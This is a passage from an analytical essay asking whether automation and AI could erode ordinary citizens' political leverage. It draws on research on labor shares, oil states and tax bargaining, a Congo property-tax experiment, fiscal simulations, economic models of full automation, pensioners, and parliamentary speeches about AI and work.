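Boix argues that the kind of workers employers need matters more than whether they need workers at all. The factories of the first industrial revolution replaced skilled craftsmen with large numbers of unskilled workers. In Britain, the labor share fell from about 60% in 1800 to 45% by 1845, and men were shorter on average in 1850 than in 1760. With so much inequality and conflict, neither the old elites nor the new industrialists would accept universal suffrage.

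Electricity and the assembly line created demand for semiskilled workers who could read instructions and repair machines. Average pay in the US car industry rose from $594 a year in 1904 to more than $1,600 by 1924. Boix thinks the resulting prosperity and a more equal distribution of income made it possible to combine universal suffrage with capitalism. Information technology has since raised demand for highly skilled workers and made much routine semiskilled work unnecessary. Boix connects these changes with growing inequality and political polarization.

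This history fits the distinction between being needed and having leverage. A cotton mill could not run without workers, but its owner could easily replace any one of them, including anyone who went on strike. A worker who knows how to repair the machines is harder to replace. Workers' political position could therefore deteriorate long before machines do most of the work, if employers come to need a smaller and more skilled group.

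The timing of democratization fits less well. In 1914 about a fifth of independent countries had competitive elections and the vote for all men. Soon after the First World War, 42% did. The kinds of jobs people held can't have changed that much in a few years, so the war, including states' need for soldiers and the collapse of empires, seems a better explanation. By 1940 the number of these countries had fallen from 28 to 13, although the new methods of production were still spreading. Boix warns against assuming that technology determines political outcomes and gives governments' choices a large role.

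### When lost income mobilizes voters

A falling labor share could also make workers more politically active. In a standard economic model that Alvarez Barreno discusses, voters with below-average incomes vote to tax those who earn more. Suppose the average income is 100 and the typical voter earns 70. A 10% tax on all incomes, with the revenue shared equally, costs this voter 7 and pays back 10, a gain of 3. If income shifts toward owners and the typical voter now earns 60 while the average stays at 100, the gain rises to 4. Voters then have more reason to demand redistribution, which offsets some of the shift if governments respond.

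Julian Jacobs's *What is Work For?* (2026) reviews research that associates workers' exposure to automation with support for right-wing populist parties, many of which do not favor larger transfers. Transfers to people who have fallen behind do not seem to prevent this support.

Jacobs, who works at Oxford and Google DeepMind, suggests that people who lose their work miss its status and purpose as well as the pay. In his survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, a fifth of workers said they would keep their jobs even if guaranteed an income of up to 120% of their salary. Among people who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry, those who valued work mainly for its purpose, companionship or status showed the steepest increases in the belief that the political system is rigged. People who worked mainly for the money were the most supportive of redistribution.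 The survey can't show that fear of AI caused these views, since pessimistic people may expect the worst from both AI and politics.

Unions may influence which of these reactions prevails. The Boston Review essay argues that unions used to organize politics around wages and living standards, where compromise is possible, and that their decline made it easier to mobilize people around resentment of other groups. If so, losing a job to automation could have different political effects in a town with a strong union than in one without.

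A backlash shows that people who have lost income can still affect elections, but not that governments then give them what they want. The research Jacobs reviews is mainly about votes and attitudes. Testing whether policy responded would require comparing what workers exposed to automation wanted with what governments did after those workers switched parties, while accounting for what other voters wanted. The sharp rise in US import duties might count as a response to people who lost industrial jobs, but governments also raise duties for revenue or as a bargaining tool.

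Lindqvist and colleagues find that Europeans get little more of what they want when their preferred party governs, which is some reason to doubt that switching parties would help voters much. But an average across all policies could hide a large effect on the few issues that voters who switch care about most, such as immigration. If those issues have little to do with pay, a government could become more responsive to workers while their share of income continues to fall.

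## What happens when governments stop depending on taxes from work

Workers might also have political influence because governments depend on their taxes, and so need them to be productive and willing to pay. Researchers have tested this idea mainly by studying oil states, and more recently through an experiment in Congo.

### How taxing people could give them a say

In the usual historical account, rulers in early modern Europe began to tax their subjects more systematically to pay for wars. The subjects resisted until the rulers made concessions, such as a parliament with some control over spending. Political scientists call this tax bargaining.

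Suppose a ruler raises 80 from taxes on work and 20 from royal mines. If the ruler ignores people's demands, they hide income or move away, and the ruler loses a quarter of the tax on work. That loss is 20, so the ruler will accept an elected assembly that costs 10. If work instead brings in 20 and the mines bring in 80, the loss is only 5, and the ruler refuses the assembly.

A ruler who needs people to be willing to pay taxes has a stronger reason to share power than one who only needs productive workers, since educated workers produce taxable income whether or not they can vote.

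*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had led people to demand accountability. He argued that heavy taxes caused revolts there, but not pressure for democracy.

Modern tax collection also makes it harder for workers to bargain with the government. CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026) reports that employers withheld $2,228 billion in US federal taxes from pay in the first seven months of fiscal year 2026, about 67% of the government's receipts. A worker can't easily refuse to pay a tax that the employer has already sent in. Although the government needs the money, workers can do little to deny it except work less, emigrate or vote for someone else.

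### How much revenue comes from work now

The US federal government collected $5.403 trillion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to Congress's Joint Economic Committee. Individual income taxes supplied 52.7% of this and payroll taxes 33.5%. Their combined share rose to 86.2% from 84.1% the year before, by the committee's figures, while the share from corporate taxes fell from 8.6% to 7.1%.

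The 86% overstates revenue from work because people also pay income tax on dividends, capital gains and business profits. The 67% that employers withhold is a better measure, and it is about the same as Dorrell's figure for taxes on employment in 2024. Dependence on income and payroll taxes has risen since 1960, when the headline labor share peaked. That year, they brought in about 60% of federal revenue and corporate taxes about 23%, according to the government's historical budget tables.

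A government can come to depend more on taxes from work even as the labor share falls, because tax rates change too. Suppose labor receives $60 of every $100 of income and pays tax at 30%, while capital receives $40 and pays 20%. Taxes on work then supply $18 of the $26 in revenue, or 69%. If labor's share falls to $55 and tax rates stay the same, taxes on work supply 65%. But if the government also cuts the tax on capital to 15%, they supply 71%.

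Europe also relies heavily on taxing work. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) puts the average EU tax rate in 2023 at 37.0% on labor income and 19.6% on capital income. At the paper's labor share of 51.9%, taxes on work come to about 19% of value added, roughly twice as much as taxes on capital. The OECD's *Financing of Social Protection* (2026) describes labor income as the main source of funding for social protection in most countries. Taxes took 35.1% of the cost of employing a typical single worker in the average OECD country in 2025, the highest share in almost a decade (Financial Times, *Taxes on wages hit decade high across OECD countries*).

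The fiscal version of the early-sign argument therefore has little support so far. The federal government still needs American workers' taxes, so any political influence they have lost since 1960 must have another cause.

### Whether oil hinders democracy

Oil states are the closest thing to a test of what happens when governments don't need to tax work. Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, measuring oil by fuel exports as a share of GDP and democracy on a scale from 0 to 10. After controlling for income, religion, earlier democracy scores and other factors, he found that countries with more oil were less democratic. Fuel exports of about 45% of GDP, the level in Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait, lowered the predicted democracy score by 1.5 points.

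Other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to them first, whereas the state can collect mineral income directly.

Lower taxes are only one way oil could have this effect. Governments can also spend oil money on supporters or police, and an economy built on oil may not produce the educated, specialized workforce that tends to demand democracy. To test the role of taxes, Ross controlled for the share of government revenue that came from taxes on income, profits, goods and services. Countries with a higher share were more democratic, and the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%. If that is roughly right, most of oil's effect works in other ways. The measure also combines taxes on company profits with other taxes, so it can't show whether a government funded by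 corporate taxes would behave like one funded by wage taxes.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion in 2011. They worried that countries with and without oil differ in many other ways, so they followed countries over time, using data from as far back as 1800. In graphs of 53 countries that relied on resources, they saw democracy and resource income move in opposite directions in only eight and together in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26. They also found no harm to democracy from oil in their statistical models.

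Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied using the same data. They object first to the graphs, which compare each country only with its own past and so can hide harm done by oil. Suppose an oil state's democracy score rises from 20 to 30 out of 100 while a similar country without oil goes from 20 to 55. The oil state's graph shows its 10-point gain, but not the further 25 points it might have gained without oil. Oil states as a group did become somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries democratized much more.

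This objection doesn't apply to the models that include countries without oil. The problem with those models is that Haber and Menaldo assumed oil had the same effect in every period. No country produced a significant amount of oil before 1918, and until the 1970s a few international companies kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Then governments nationalized the industry. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it did so more than twice as often as countries with it.

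Andersen and Ross used Haber and Menaldo's model but let the effect of oil change around 1980, and they found that oil hindered democracy in the later period. Lall reached the same conclusion after statistically filling in missing data. The effect also remains when the model allows for permanent differences between countries. Ross's original result disappeared under that check, so the later evidence is more convincing.

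The size of the effect is much less certain. In one model, a large increase in oil income (about $2,600 per person) lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if oil's effect changed in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it changed in 1984. Andersen and Ross concede that they can't prove nationalization was the cause. Much of the world democratized rapidly in the 1980s and 1990s, and reasons specific to the Middle East could explain why many oil states did not.

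Latin America doesn't fit the pattern. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that the region's oil-rich countries were more democratic on average than their neighbors. One possible reason is that oil money lets a government help the poor without taxing the rich, who then have less to fear from elections.

PoliSciData's *Correcting the Resource Curse* raises a newer objection, that the data include only countries that survived. Suppose there are ten small monarchies, five with oil, and larger neighbors absorb the five without it. The data will then contain only the five with oil, and oil will seem to have kept their kings in power even if it only kept the countries independent.

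### Norway and the order of events

Norway adopted a constitution in 1814, and both men and women could vote by 1913, more than half a century before companies found large oil fields off its coast. Ross saw no discernible harm to democracy from large oil discoveries in Norway, Britain or the United States. Andersen and Ross cite research finding that oil makes dictatorships less likely to become democratic but has no effect, on average, on existing democracies.

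The argument about AI is mostly about whether existing democracies would stay responsive, but the strongest evidence from oil states is about dictatorships that failed to open up. Oil could still have contributed to the failure of individual democracies even if its average effect on them is zero. Venezuela held competitive elections for decades before it became authoritarian in this century, although oil was only one of many possible causes.

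Norway is also a mild test, since oil supplies only about 30% of its government's revenue. No established democracy has gone from relying mostly on taxes from work to hardly needing them. Studies of oil also measure the form of government, such as whether a country holds free elections. A country could keep its elections, and a high democracy score, while its policies followed ordinary people's wishes less and less.

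### What happens when a government starts to tax

Weigel, in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, tested the first step of tax bargaining directly. In 2016 the provincial government in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, began its first citywide campaign to collect property tax from ordinary residents. Officials randomly assigned each of the city's 356 neighborhoods to the campaign or to the old system, in which owners were supposed to pay at the tax ministry. In the campaign neighborhoods, collectors went door to door, registering property owners and asking them to pay on the spot.

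The share of owners who paid the tax rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. Weigel then measured whether people attended town hall meetings with officials or submitted an evaluation of the government. The campaign raised participation by about 5 percentage points, or 31%, which implies an increase from roughly 16% to 21%. The average participant gave up about a day's household income in travel costs and lost time. Weigel took these measurements an average of eight months after tax collection, and the effect showed no sign of fading.

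People registered as taxpayers were more likely to participate, but those who paid were no more likely to do so than those who didn't. Many people at the meetings demanded better services before they would pay. One complained that the government was doing nothing about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?" This looks like bargaining, though Weigel also found that the campaign led residents to see the government as more capable, which could have made participation seem more worthwhile.

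ICTD, a research center on tax and development, says there is considerable evidence from case studies, surveys and laboratory experiments that taxation raises participation in developing countries. Weigel's experiment is especially useful because the tax was assigned at random.

But the experiment measured only what residents demanded, not whether the government provided it. Almost nine in ten owners in the campaign neighborhoods didn't pay, so refusing to pay was a realistic threat, which it isn't for employees whose tax is taken out of each paycheck. Kananga also gained a tax, whereas the worry about AI is that governments will stop needing taxes from work. People who have voted and complained for generations might keep doing so after their tax bills shrink.

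### AI and the tax base

Economists have started to estimate how AI would affect public budgets. Bastani and colleagues simulated the EU economy after capital takes over another 1, 5 or 10 percentage points of private-sector tasks. In the results below, automation advances half as far in public services such as health care and education.

| Additional private-sector tasks automated | Output growth | Change in deficit if services grow with demand | Change in deficit if services stay fixed |
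| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 2.2% | +0.17 | −0.31 |
| 5 points | 12.3% | +0.87 | −1.54 |
| 10 points | 28.0% | +1.77 | −3.11 |

The deficits exclude interest and are in percentage points of value added. Output growth is for the case where services grow with demand.

In the 5-point scenario, the labor share falls by about 4.5 points. Each point that moves from labor to capital lowers tax revenue as a share of the economy by 0.174 points, because the tax rate on capital is 17.4 percentage points lower than the rate on labor. This shift accounts for 0.79 points of the 0.87-point loss in the table. Tax revenue still rises in absolute terms, but more slowly than the economy. If governments provided no more health care or education than before, the growth would more than make up for the loss.

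Governments could also balance the budget by letting pensions and other benefits grow only with prices or wages. Bastani and colleagues find that this would save more than enough to do so in every EU-wide scenario, though the incomes of people who live on benefits would then grow more slowly than the economy. Countries whose capital belongs to foreigners have a harder problem, because much of the new income goes abroad. If foreign investors supply all the new capital, the deficit grows in the 5-point scenario even when services stay fixed.

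These scenarios are fairly mild, since everyone keeps a job and wages rise. Even after the 10-point shock, work would supply about 59% of the revenue from taxes on labor and capital income, down from 67%, so an EU government would still depend heavily on its workers.

Long (2026) argues in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* that the US tax base is not at risk. Long calculates that the labor share would have to drop from 57% to about 52% in a single year for tax revenue to fall at all. For revenue to stay below its starting level for ten years, the share would have to fall to about 21%. Long considers this close to implausible because displaced workers have always moved into new jobs. Long also warns that taxing capital more would discourage investment in AI.

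The 21% threshold depends on a generous test, because Long's revenue figures imply that the economy grows by more than 4% a year, which for the United States includes inflation. If it grew by 2% a year after inflation, the same method would give a threshold of about 39% in year ten. Even then, revenue would only match its original purchasing power, while an aging population needs more pensions and health care. However, the model is too pessimistic in assuming that governments collect no extra tax on income that shifts to capital.

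Long calculates whether governments will have enough money, but the political argument depends on where that money comes from. Suppose AI makes an economy three times as large and the labor share falls from 60% to 20%. Workers earn as much as before, and with unchanged tax rates the government collects more than before, but most of its revenue now comes from capital. Kuwait's government also has plenty of money without depending on taxes from work.

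There is also a limit to how much governments can raise by taxing work harder. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, take a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood:

maximum labor tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the capital share and ε measures how strongly taxable labor income shrinks as taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the maximum revenue is 46% of GDP when the labor share is 60%, but 18% when it is 20%. The 18% is slightly less than EU countries now collect from work at rates far below those that would maximize revenue.

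Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax to make up for lost tax revenue from work. Tokens are the pieces of text that AI models process, and AI companies commonly charge by the token. With a 10% tax, a company that bills a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The tax would apply only to final consumers, and the country where people use the AI would collect it, so countries without AI companies would also get revenue. Cloud computing providers would check the token counts.

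The consumer-only rule avoids taxing AI at every stage of production, but it also exempts AI that businesses buy to do their workers' jobs. The tax might therefore replace little of the revenue lost to automation.

Irwin and colleagues also want the token tax to protect citizens from losing influence. They compare a future state funded by AI revenue with rentier states, and argue for passing the tax before governments lose their incentive to look after their people. But the tax would itself make the state depend on AI revenue, so it would not restore the government's need for people's work any more than other redistribution would.

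They also claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on their citizens. The Gulf monarchies suggest a different danger, that a government can keep people comfortable without giving them much say in how they are governed.

### Where the comparison with oil breaks down

Income from AI goes first to private companies, and a government gets a share only by taxing or owning them. In Andersen and Ross's account, oil began to hinder democracy when governments took the profits. AI today looks more like oil before the 1970s, when a few large companies kept most of the money. If that comparison holds, the first danger is the companies' influence over the government, and the rentier problem comes later, once the state can live on their profits.

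A state that depends on a few AI companies for revenue would also have to bargain with them. Irwin and colleagues point out that multinational companies can move ownership of software and other intangible assets to places with low taxes. An oil field can't be moved. By the logic of tax bargaining, the AI companies' owners could demand a say in return for paying, whereas a national oil company gives a ruler money with fewer such conditions. There may also be far fewer of these owners than of the taxpayers they replace, which would make it easier for them to organize.

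Rich democracies already have tax offices, independent courts and voters who are used to removing governments, advantages that most oil states lacked. Norway's experience suggests that this head start matters. Voters could also decide how to tax or share AI income before it becomes the state's main source of money, a choice most people in the oil monarchies never had.

AI could be worse than oil in one respect. When oil or aid money runs short, a government may have to rely on taxing its people again. Ross cites a study of Jordan, where falling foreign aid and remittances in the 1980s led to more pressure for political representation. Oil leaves most other work for people to do, so they still have income to tax. If AI did most work better and more cheaply than people, a government that lost its AI revenue would have much less to gain from taxing them.

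## What past trends can show about AI

No democracy has yet had an economy that could run without most of its people. The evidence on labor shares, responsiveness and taxes therefore comes almost entirely from societies that depend on workers. Whether it supports a prediction about AI depends on what else could explain it, and on whether the same patterns would continue in a society that did not depend on most of its workers.

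### Four explanations of the same data

On the early-sign view, decoupling is already under way. *AI's economic peril to democracy* (Bell and Korinek, 2024) describes how it could reinforce itself, as inequality caused by AI gives elites more influence, which weakens democracy and makes it less able to reduce inequality. If this process has already begun, responsiveness to ordinary people should have fallen over the past few decades, especially where workers lost the most leverage.

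A less dramatic explanation may be that the affluent have always had more influence. If so, studies should find that governments favored the affluent in every period, with no clear trend.

Governments might also stay about as responsive as they are now until their need for most people's work falls below some threshold, in which case today's data should look fairly normal. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, reads part of the paper's argument this way. In that reading, cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive, and that constraint disappears once AI makes human labor obsolete.

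The most optimistic possibility is that democracies correct for workers' income losses. People who lose income vote for parties that promise to restore it, and governments respond because they want to stay in office. If so, losses should lead first to protest and party switching, and later to policy changes.

These hypotheses can each be partly true. For example, voters might correct their losses for decades, then lose the ability to do so once the economy no longer needs them. The table lists rough judgments of how likely each finding would be under each hypothesis.

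| Finding | Decoupling under way | Steady inequality | Threshold | Correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The US labor share is at a record low | Likely | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Policy matches the wishes of the affluent more often | Likely | Likely | Possible | Possible |
| Studies find no clear long-run fall in responsiveness | Less likely | Likely | Likely | Possible |
| Transfers to the middle class kept pace with top incomes | Less likely | Likely | Likely | Likely |
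| Taxes withheld from pay still supply about two thirds of US federal revenue | Less likely | Possible | Likely | Possible |
| Right-to-work laws reduced turnout and Democratic votes | Likely | Less likely | Possible | Less likely |
| Workers exposed to automation turn to populist parties | Possible | Possible | Possible | Likely |

The two most cited findings, in the top rows, do the least to distinguish between the hypotheses. Stable transfers and continued reliance on taxes on work count somewhat against decoupling. The effect of right-to-work laws counts against the idea that workers' influence never changes, though those laws weakened unions without reducing employers' need for workers.

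Bayes' rule shows how little a finding of this kind should change someone's mind. Suppose a person gives decoupling a 20% chance before seeing any data, and then learns that the labor share has fallen and that policy tilts toward the affluent. The person thinks there was an 80% chance of seeing this if decoupling is under way, and a 60% chance if one of the rival hypotheses is right. The new probability is

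(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.16 / 0.64 = 25%

The finding fits decoupling well but fits the rival explanations almost as well, so it raises the probability of decoupling by only 5 points. It would take five independent findings of the same strength to raise that probability to just above 50%. Findings about responsiveness are far from independent, since many of them come from the same few collections of polls.

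Weak evidence against decoupling should have a small effect too. Suppose the data in a study of trends are so noisy that it would find no clear decline in responsiveness 60% of the time even if responsiveness had declined, and 90% of the time if it hadn't. Finding no clear decline would then lower the probability from 25% to 18%.

### Predicting beyond the range of the data

The headline US labor share has fallen by almost 11 points since 2000, but workers still receive over half of the income it covers, and firms would stop operating within days if their staff stayed home. Past data therefore describe what happens when a labor share falls from the 60–70% range to the 50–60% range. The worry about AI is that it could reduce the share to 10% or nearly zero.

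Suppose researchers measured responsiveness perfectly and found a slope of 0.40 when the labor share was 64% and 0.38 when it was 54%. If the slope falls linearly with the labor share, it would still be about 0.27 when the labor share reached zero. But the same measurements also fit a slope that declines slowly until the labor share reaches 30% and then drops to zero. More data from between 54% and 64% would not help researchers choose between these two possibilities.

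The bargaining example from the start gives one reason to expect a sudden change. In that example, a government returns a benefit worth 1 only if a group's cooperation, L, is worth more than 1. The government still returns the benefit if L falls from 6 to 5, but keeps it if L falls from 1.1 to 0.9.

Real governments make many such decisions, and the stakes vary. If the stakes are spread evenly between 0 and 10, a fall in L from 6 to 5 makes the government start ignoring the group on another tenth of the decisions. The group's influence then declines gradually, and past data would contain some trace of the decline. No one seems to have measured how the stakes are distributed, so it is hard to say which version is closer to the truth.

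Policy Circle's *AI oligarchy could break democracy's old bargain* reports Oxford political economist Jean-Paul Carvalho's historical argument for a threshold. Feudal lords needed peasants, clerks, smiths and soldiers, and industrialists needed workers and managers. However unequal these societies were, their rulers depended on human labor. If Carvalho is right, all of recorded history lies on one side of the threshold. A calm record up to now neither refutes nor supports the fear, because the threshold hypothesis would fit almost any record from before AI did most of the work.

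### How low the labor share goes in models of full automation

Economists have modeled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work people can do, to try to work out what would happen outside the range of past data. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) treat work as many small tasks that differ in how much computing power a machine needs to do them. In their model, the tasks complement one another, so a shortage of one is hard to make up with more of the rest.

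The model starts with a labor share of 66%, when machines can do about 61% of tasks. With a fixed amount of capital, the model implies that the labor share would fall to 46% once machines could do 70% of tasks, and to 18% at 82%. At 82%, labor is no longer scarcer than capital, and a unit of labor earns only as much as a unit of capital. In practice, automation encourages firms to build more capital, which raises the value of the tasks that only people can do. Wages therefore depend on how fast capital grows relative to automation.

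Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of this race:

- If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year, wages nearly keep up, and the labor share declines slightly.
- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise a little at first but collapse before automation is complete. Output eventually grows by 18% a year.
- If machines can do everything within five years, wages collapse after about three.
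- If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough capital to make labor scarce again.

After a collapse, the labor share in the model equals labor divided by the sum of labor and capital. If there are nine units of capital for each unit of labor, the share is 10%. If capital then grows by 18% a year, the share falls to about 2% after a decade.

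The labor share can also go to zero while wages rise quickly. Korinek and Suh consider a case in which some human tasks always remain, and their simulation's parameters imply two critical rates of automation. If machines take over less than 9% of the remaining tasks each year, the labor share settles at a positive level. If they take over more than 18%, wages stagnate and the share goes to zero. Between these rates, the paper reports a long-run labor share of one, but this appears to be a mistake. Wages in that range grow more slowly than output, so the share must shrink toward zero. At a rate of 12%, for example, the paper's formulas imply that wages grow by 12% a year and output by 18%.

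Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do every kind of work at some finite cost in computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He separates bottleneck work, which an economy needs more and more of if it is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. Bottleneck work might include producing energy and food or advancing science, and supplementary work might include hospitality and live performance. AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work. Since a machine could do any worker's job, no one can earn more than the computing power that would replace them is worth, which gives

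labor share ≤ H / (Q + H)

where H is the computing power needed to replicate all human work and Q is the computing power of machines. When Q is a tenth of H, the limit is 91%. When they are equal it is 50%, and when Q is a hundred times H it is 1%. Nearly all of the fall takes place while computing power grows a thousandfold, and before that the limit is too high to matter.

That stage is still some way off, by the estimates Restrepo cites. He puts the capacity of the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations per second and that of one human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so all computers together match 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Even if the model were exactly right, we could not learn about such a future from today's labor share.

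Total wages in Restrepo's model never fall below their level before AGI. Any group of workers could in principle set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so employers in a competitive market have to pay workers as a whole at least that much. The argument weakens if production also needs land or energy, because the people in the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Higher wages would not preserve workers' leverage, however. Restrepo notes that "we would not be missed" in the AGI world if half of all people stopped working, whereas today the economy would collapse.

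Trammell and Patel explain in *Capital in the 22nd Century* why the past is a poor guide to how AI will affect the labor share. Capital's share of income in developed countries has historically stayed between 20% and 40%, because machines needed workers, and as owners accumulated more machines, they earned less on each one. Robots that need no workers would remove this limit, and the capital share would rise toward 100%. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth and 42% own no stock, so without redistribution many people would receive almost none of the income from capital.

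Other economists dispute the assumptions. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if even one essential physical task cannot be automated, the labor share can settle above zero. In the model's simplest case, it equals the weight of physical work in production. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will still have to check what AI produces, and that this checking will become the bottleneck. Both objections depend on a limit to AI's abilities, in physical work or in checking its own output, and they weaken if AI overcomes that limit. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, derive a condition that determines whether capital owners end up with all income, so even near-complete automation need not lead to that result.

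| Model or scenario | What machines can do | Long-run labor share | Wages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korinek and Suh, business as usual | 1% more of the remaining tasks each year | Somewhat below 66% | Rise |
| Korinek and Suh, AGI in 5 or 20 years | Everything | Toward zero | Collapse, then stagnate |
| Restrepo | Everything, at some cost in computing power | Toward zero | Total at least as high as before AGI |
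| Trammell and Patel | Everything | Toward zero | Not the focus |
| *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* | Everything except an essential physical task | Positive | Rise with output |

People might also prefer some goods because a person makes them. Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives an example in which machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human-made ones, such as concerts, at most 1. With one unit of human work available, the example's formula implies a labor share of 9% when there is one unit of machine-made goods per person, 52% when there are five, and 99% when there are ten. The share rises because people who already have plenty of machine-made goods spend their money on human-made ones instead.

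Trammell still expects the labor share to fall toward zero in practice. Land and natural beaches will stay scarce too, governments could spend without limit on competing armies, and people at a concert give up time they could spend on entertainment that machines might make far more enjoyable. All arts, entertainment and recreation currently account for 1.1% of US GDP, and wages in the sector for less than 0.6%. Trammell adds that a stable labor share below 5% would affect who has influence in much the same way as one near zero.

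A high labor share would not necessarily preserve workers' leverage. Borretti, in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, points out that if all the world's podcasters, personal chefs and craft brewers went on strike, nothing would happen. If most people did such work, the labor share could be high even though the economy could easily do without them.

### Pensioners, who have votes but do little paid work

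Pensioners fare reasonably well on average, which suggests that governments don't look after people only in return for their work. According to the OECD's *Incomes of older people*, the average income of people over 65 was 87% of the population average in 2022, about 5 points higher than in 2000. In the United States it was 94.5%, a rise of 11 points. In the average country, public transfers supplied 56% of older people's income and work supplied only 27%, some of which was probably earned by younger relatives in the same household.

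These transfers are expensive. The average OECD country spent 9.4% of GDP, about a fifth of government spending, on old-age and survivor programs in 2023, according to the OECD's *Old-age pensions*. Older people's relative income rose even as their numbers grew. For every 100 people aged 20 to 64, there were 22 people aged 65 or over in 2000 and 33 in 2025, according to the OECD's *Rapidly ageing populations will continue to put pressure on pension systems* (2025).

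Many older people are poor despite these averages. The OECD's *Old-age income poverty* counts 14.8% of people over 65 as poor, compared with 11.5% of the whole population. The old-age rate is 23% in the United States and 40% in South Korea. The average old-age rate has risen by almost 2 percentage points since 2011, while poverty in the whole population has fallen slightly.

Pensioners' votes are the obvious explanation for their treatment, but there are others. *Age inequalities in political representation* (Stockemer and Sundström, 2023) notes that politicians around the world tend to be much older than the average voter. *Ageing equally* disputes the idea that older voters act as a single pressure group. Governments may keep pensions generous because younger people want them too, so generous pensions are evidence of congruence rather than responsiveness.

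Defenders of the leverage argument can reply that pensioners' votes count within a system that workers sustain. Workers pay for most pensions, and they have reasons to accept the cost, because they have parents and expect to retire. Suppose every person of working age has a job and a pension is worth 60% of a wage. Pensions then cost about 20% of wages when there are 33 pensioners per 100 workers, and about 31% when there are 52, the ratio the OECD projects for 2050.

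Governments have already begun to limit this cost. The OECD's *Long-term projections of public pension expenditure* projects that EU spending on public pensions will rise only from 9.9% of GDP in 2023 to 10.9% in 2050, partly because existing laws will lower future pensions relative to wages and raise the pension age. In the United States, the Social Security trust fund will run out in 2032, and benefits will then drop by 22% unless Congress acts, according to *AI May Force These Workers to Retire Earlier Than Planned*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College.

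Pensions depend on what workers can pay, a problem that AI could ease by making the economy richer. That dependence doesn't show that pensioners' political influence also depends on workers. Establishing this would require evidence that elections keep their power only because the state needs workers, and a country that still has a large workforce can't provide that evidence.

Pensioners are therefore good evidence that a state can serve a group well without needing that group's work. They don't settle whether a state must need somebody's work to serve people well. If AI did nearly everything, almost everyone would be like a pensioner, with a vote but without needed work, and the state would no longer depend on a large group of workers.

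### Whether influence passes to rich people or to AI systems

Even a clear finding that workers had lost influence would not show who had gained it. Carvalho thinks the danger is the elite that AI creates, which would use AI as its tool. Kulveit and colleagues worry that all humans could lose influence, including those who own the AI systems.

Suppose workers receive half of national income in each of two countries. In one, shareholders and executives decide what companies build, whom they hire and which politicians they support. In the other, AI systems make almost all of these decisions, and the shareholders receive dividends but can no longer follow or change what their companies do. Statisticians would report a labor share of 50% in both, because national accounts assign a machine's earnings to its owner.

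*Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) models a society in which AI replaces all skilled workers and rich company owners hold all political power. Each owner sells one good, and people buy necessities before luxuries. Some owners in the model still want to tax themselves, because they need customers.

For example, suppose a worker's wage buys the ten most basic goods, each at a price of 1, and each good costs 0.5 to make. Workers can't afford the twelfth good, so its producer has no ordinary customers. A tax of one third on profits, paid out equally as a basic income, would let everyone afford twelve goods. The producer of the twelfth good would support the tax, but the producer of a necessity, who already sells to everyone, would not. Saint-Paul finds that if producers compete by lobbying, those who make necessities can outbid the others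 and block redistribution completely. Ordinary people then have no say in a dispute among the rich on which their living standards depend.

The owners in this model are people, and some of them need a mass market. AI systems with real control over companies might need neither customers nor owners. One possible remedy, giving every citizen shares in AI companies, would spread income, but it would spread influence only if shareholders still controlled those companies.

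### How legislatures are responding so far

Many people already worry about what AI will do to jobs, so researchers can check whether their representatives are responding. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for terms related to AI and automation, then used a language model to identify and classify 5,317 speeches about AI and work. On 538 speeches that a person had also coded, the model correctly judged whether a speech was relevant 98% of the time.

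The share of speeches about AI and work is growing quickly from a very low level. Speeches that mentioned AI rose from 1.06% of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026, and the share of these that concerned work rose from 18% to 34%. Together, these figures imply that speeches about AI and work rose from about 0.2% of all speeches to about 0.6%.

| What speakers proposed | Share of proposals |
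| --- | --- |
| Support for adopting AI and investing in it | 55.2% |
| Regulation or restriction | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation for people who lose out | 2.3% |

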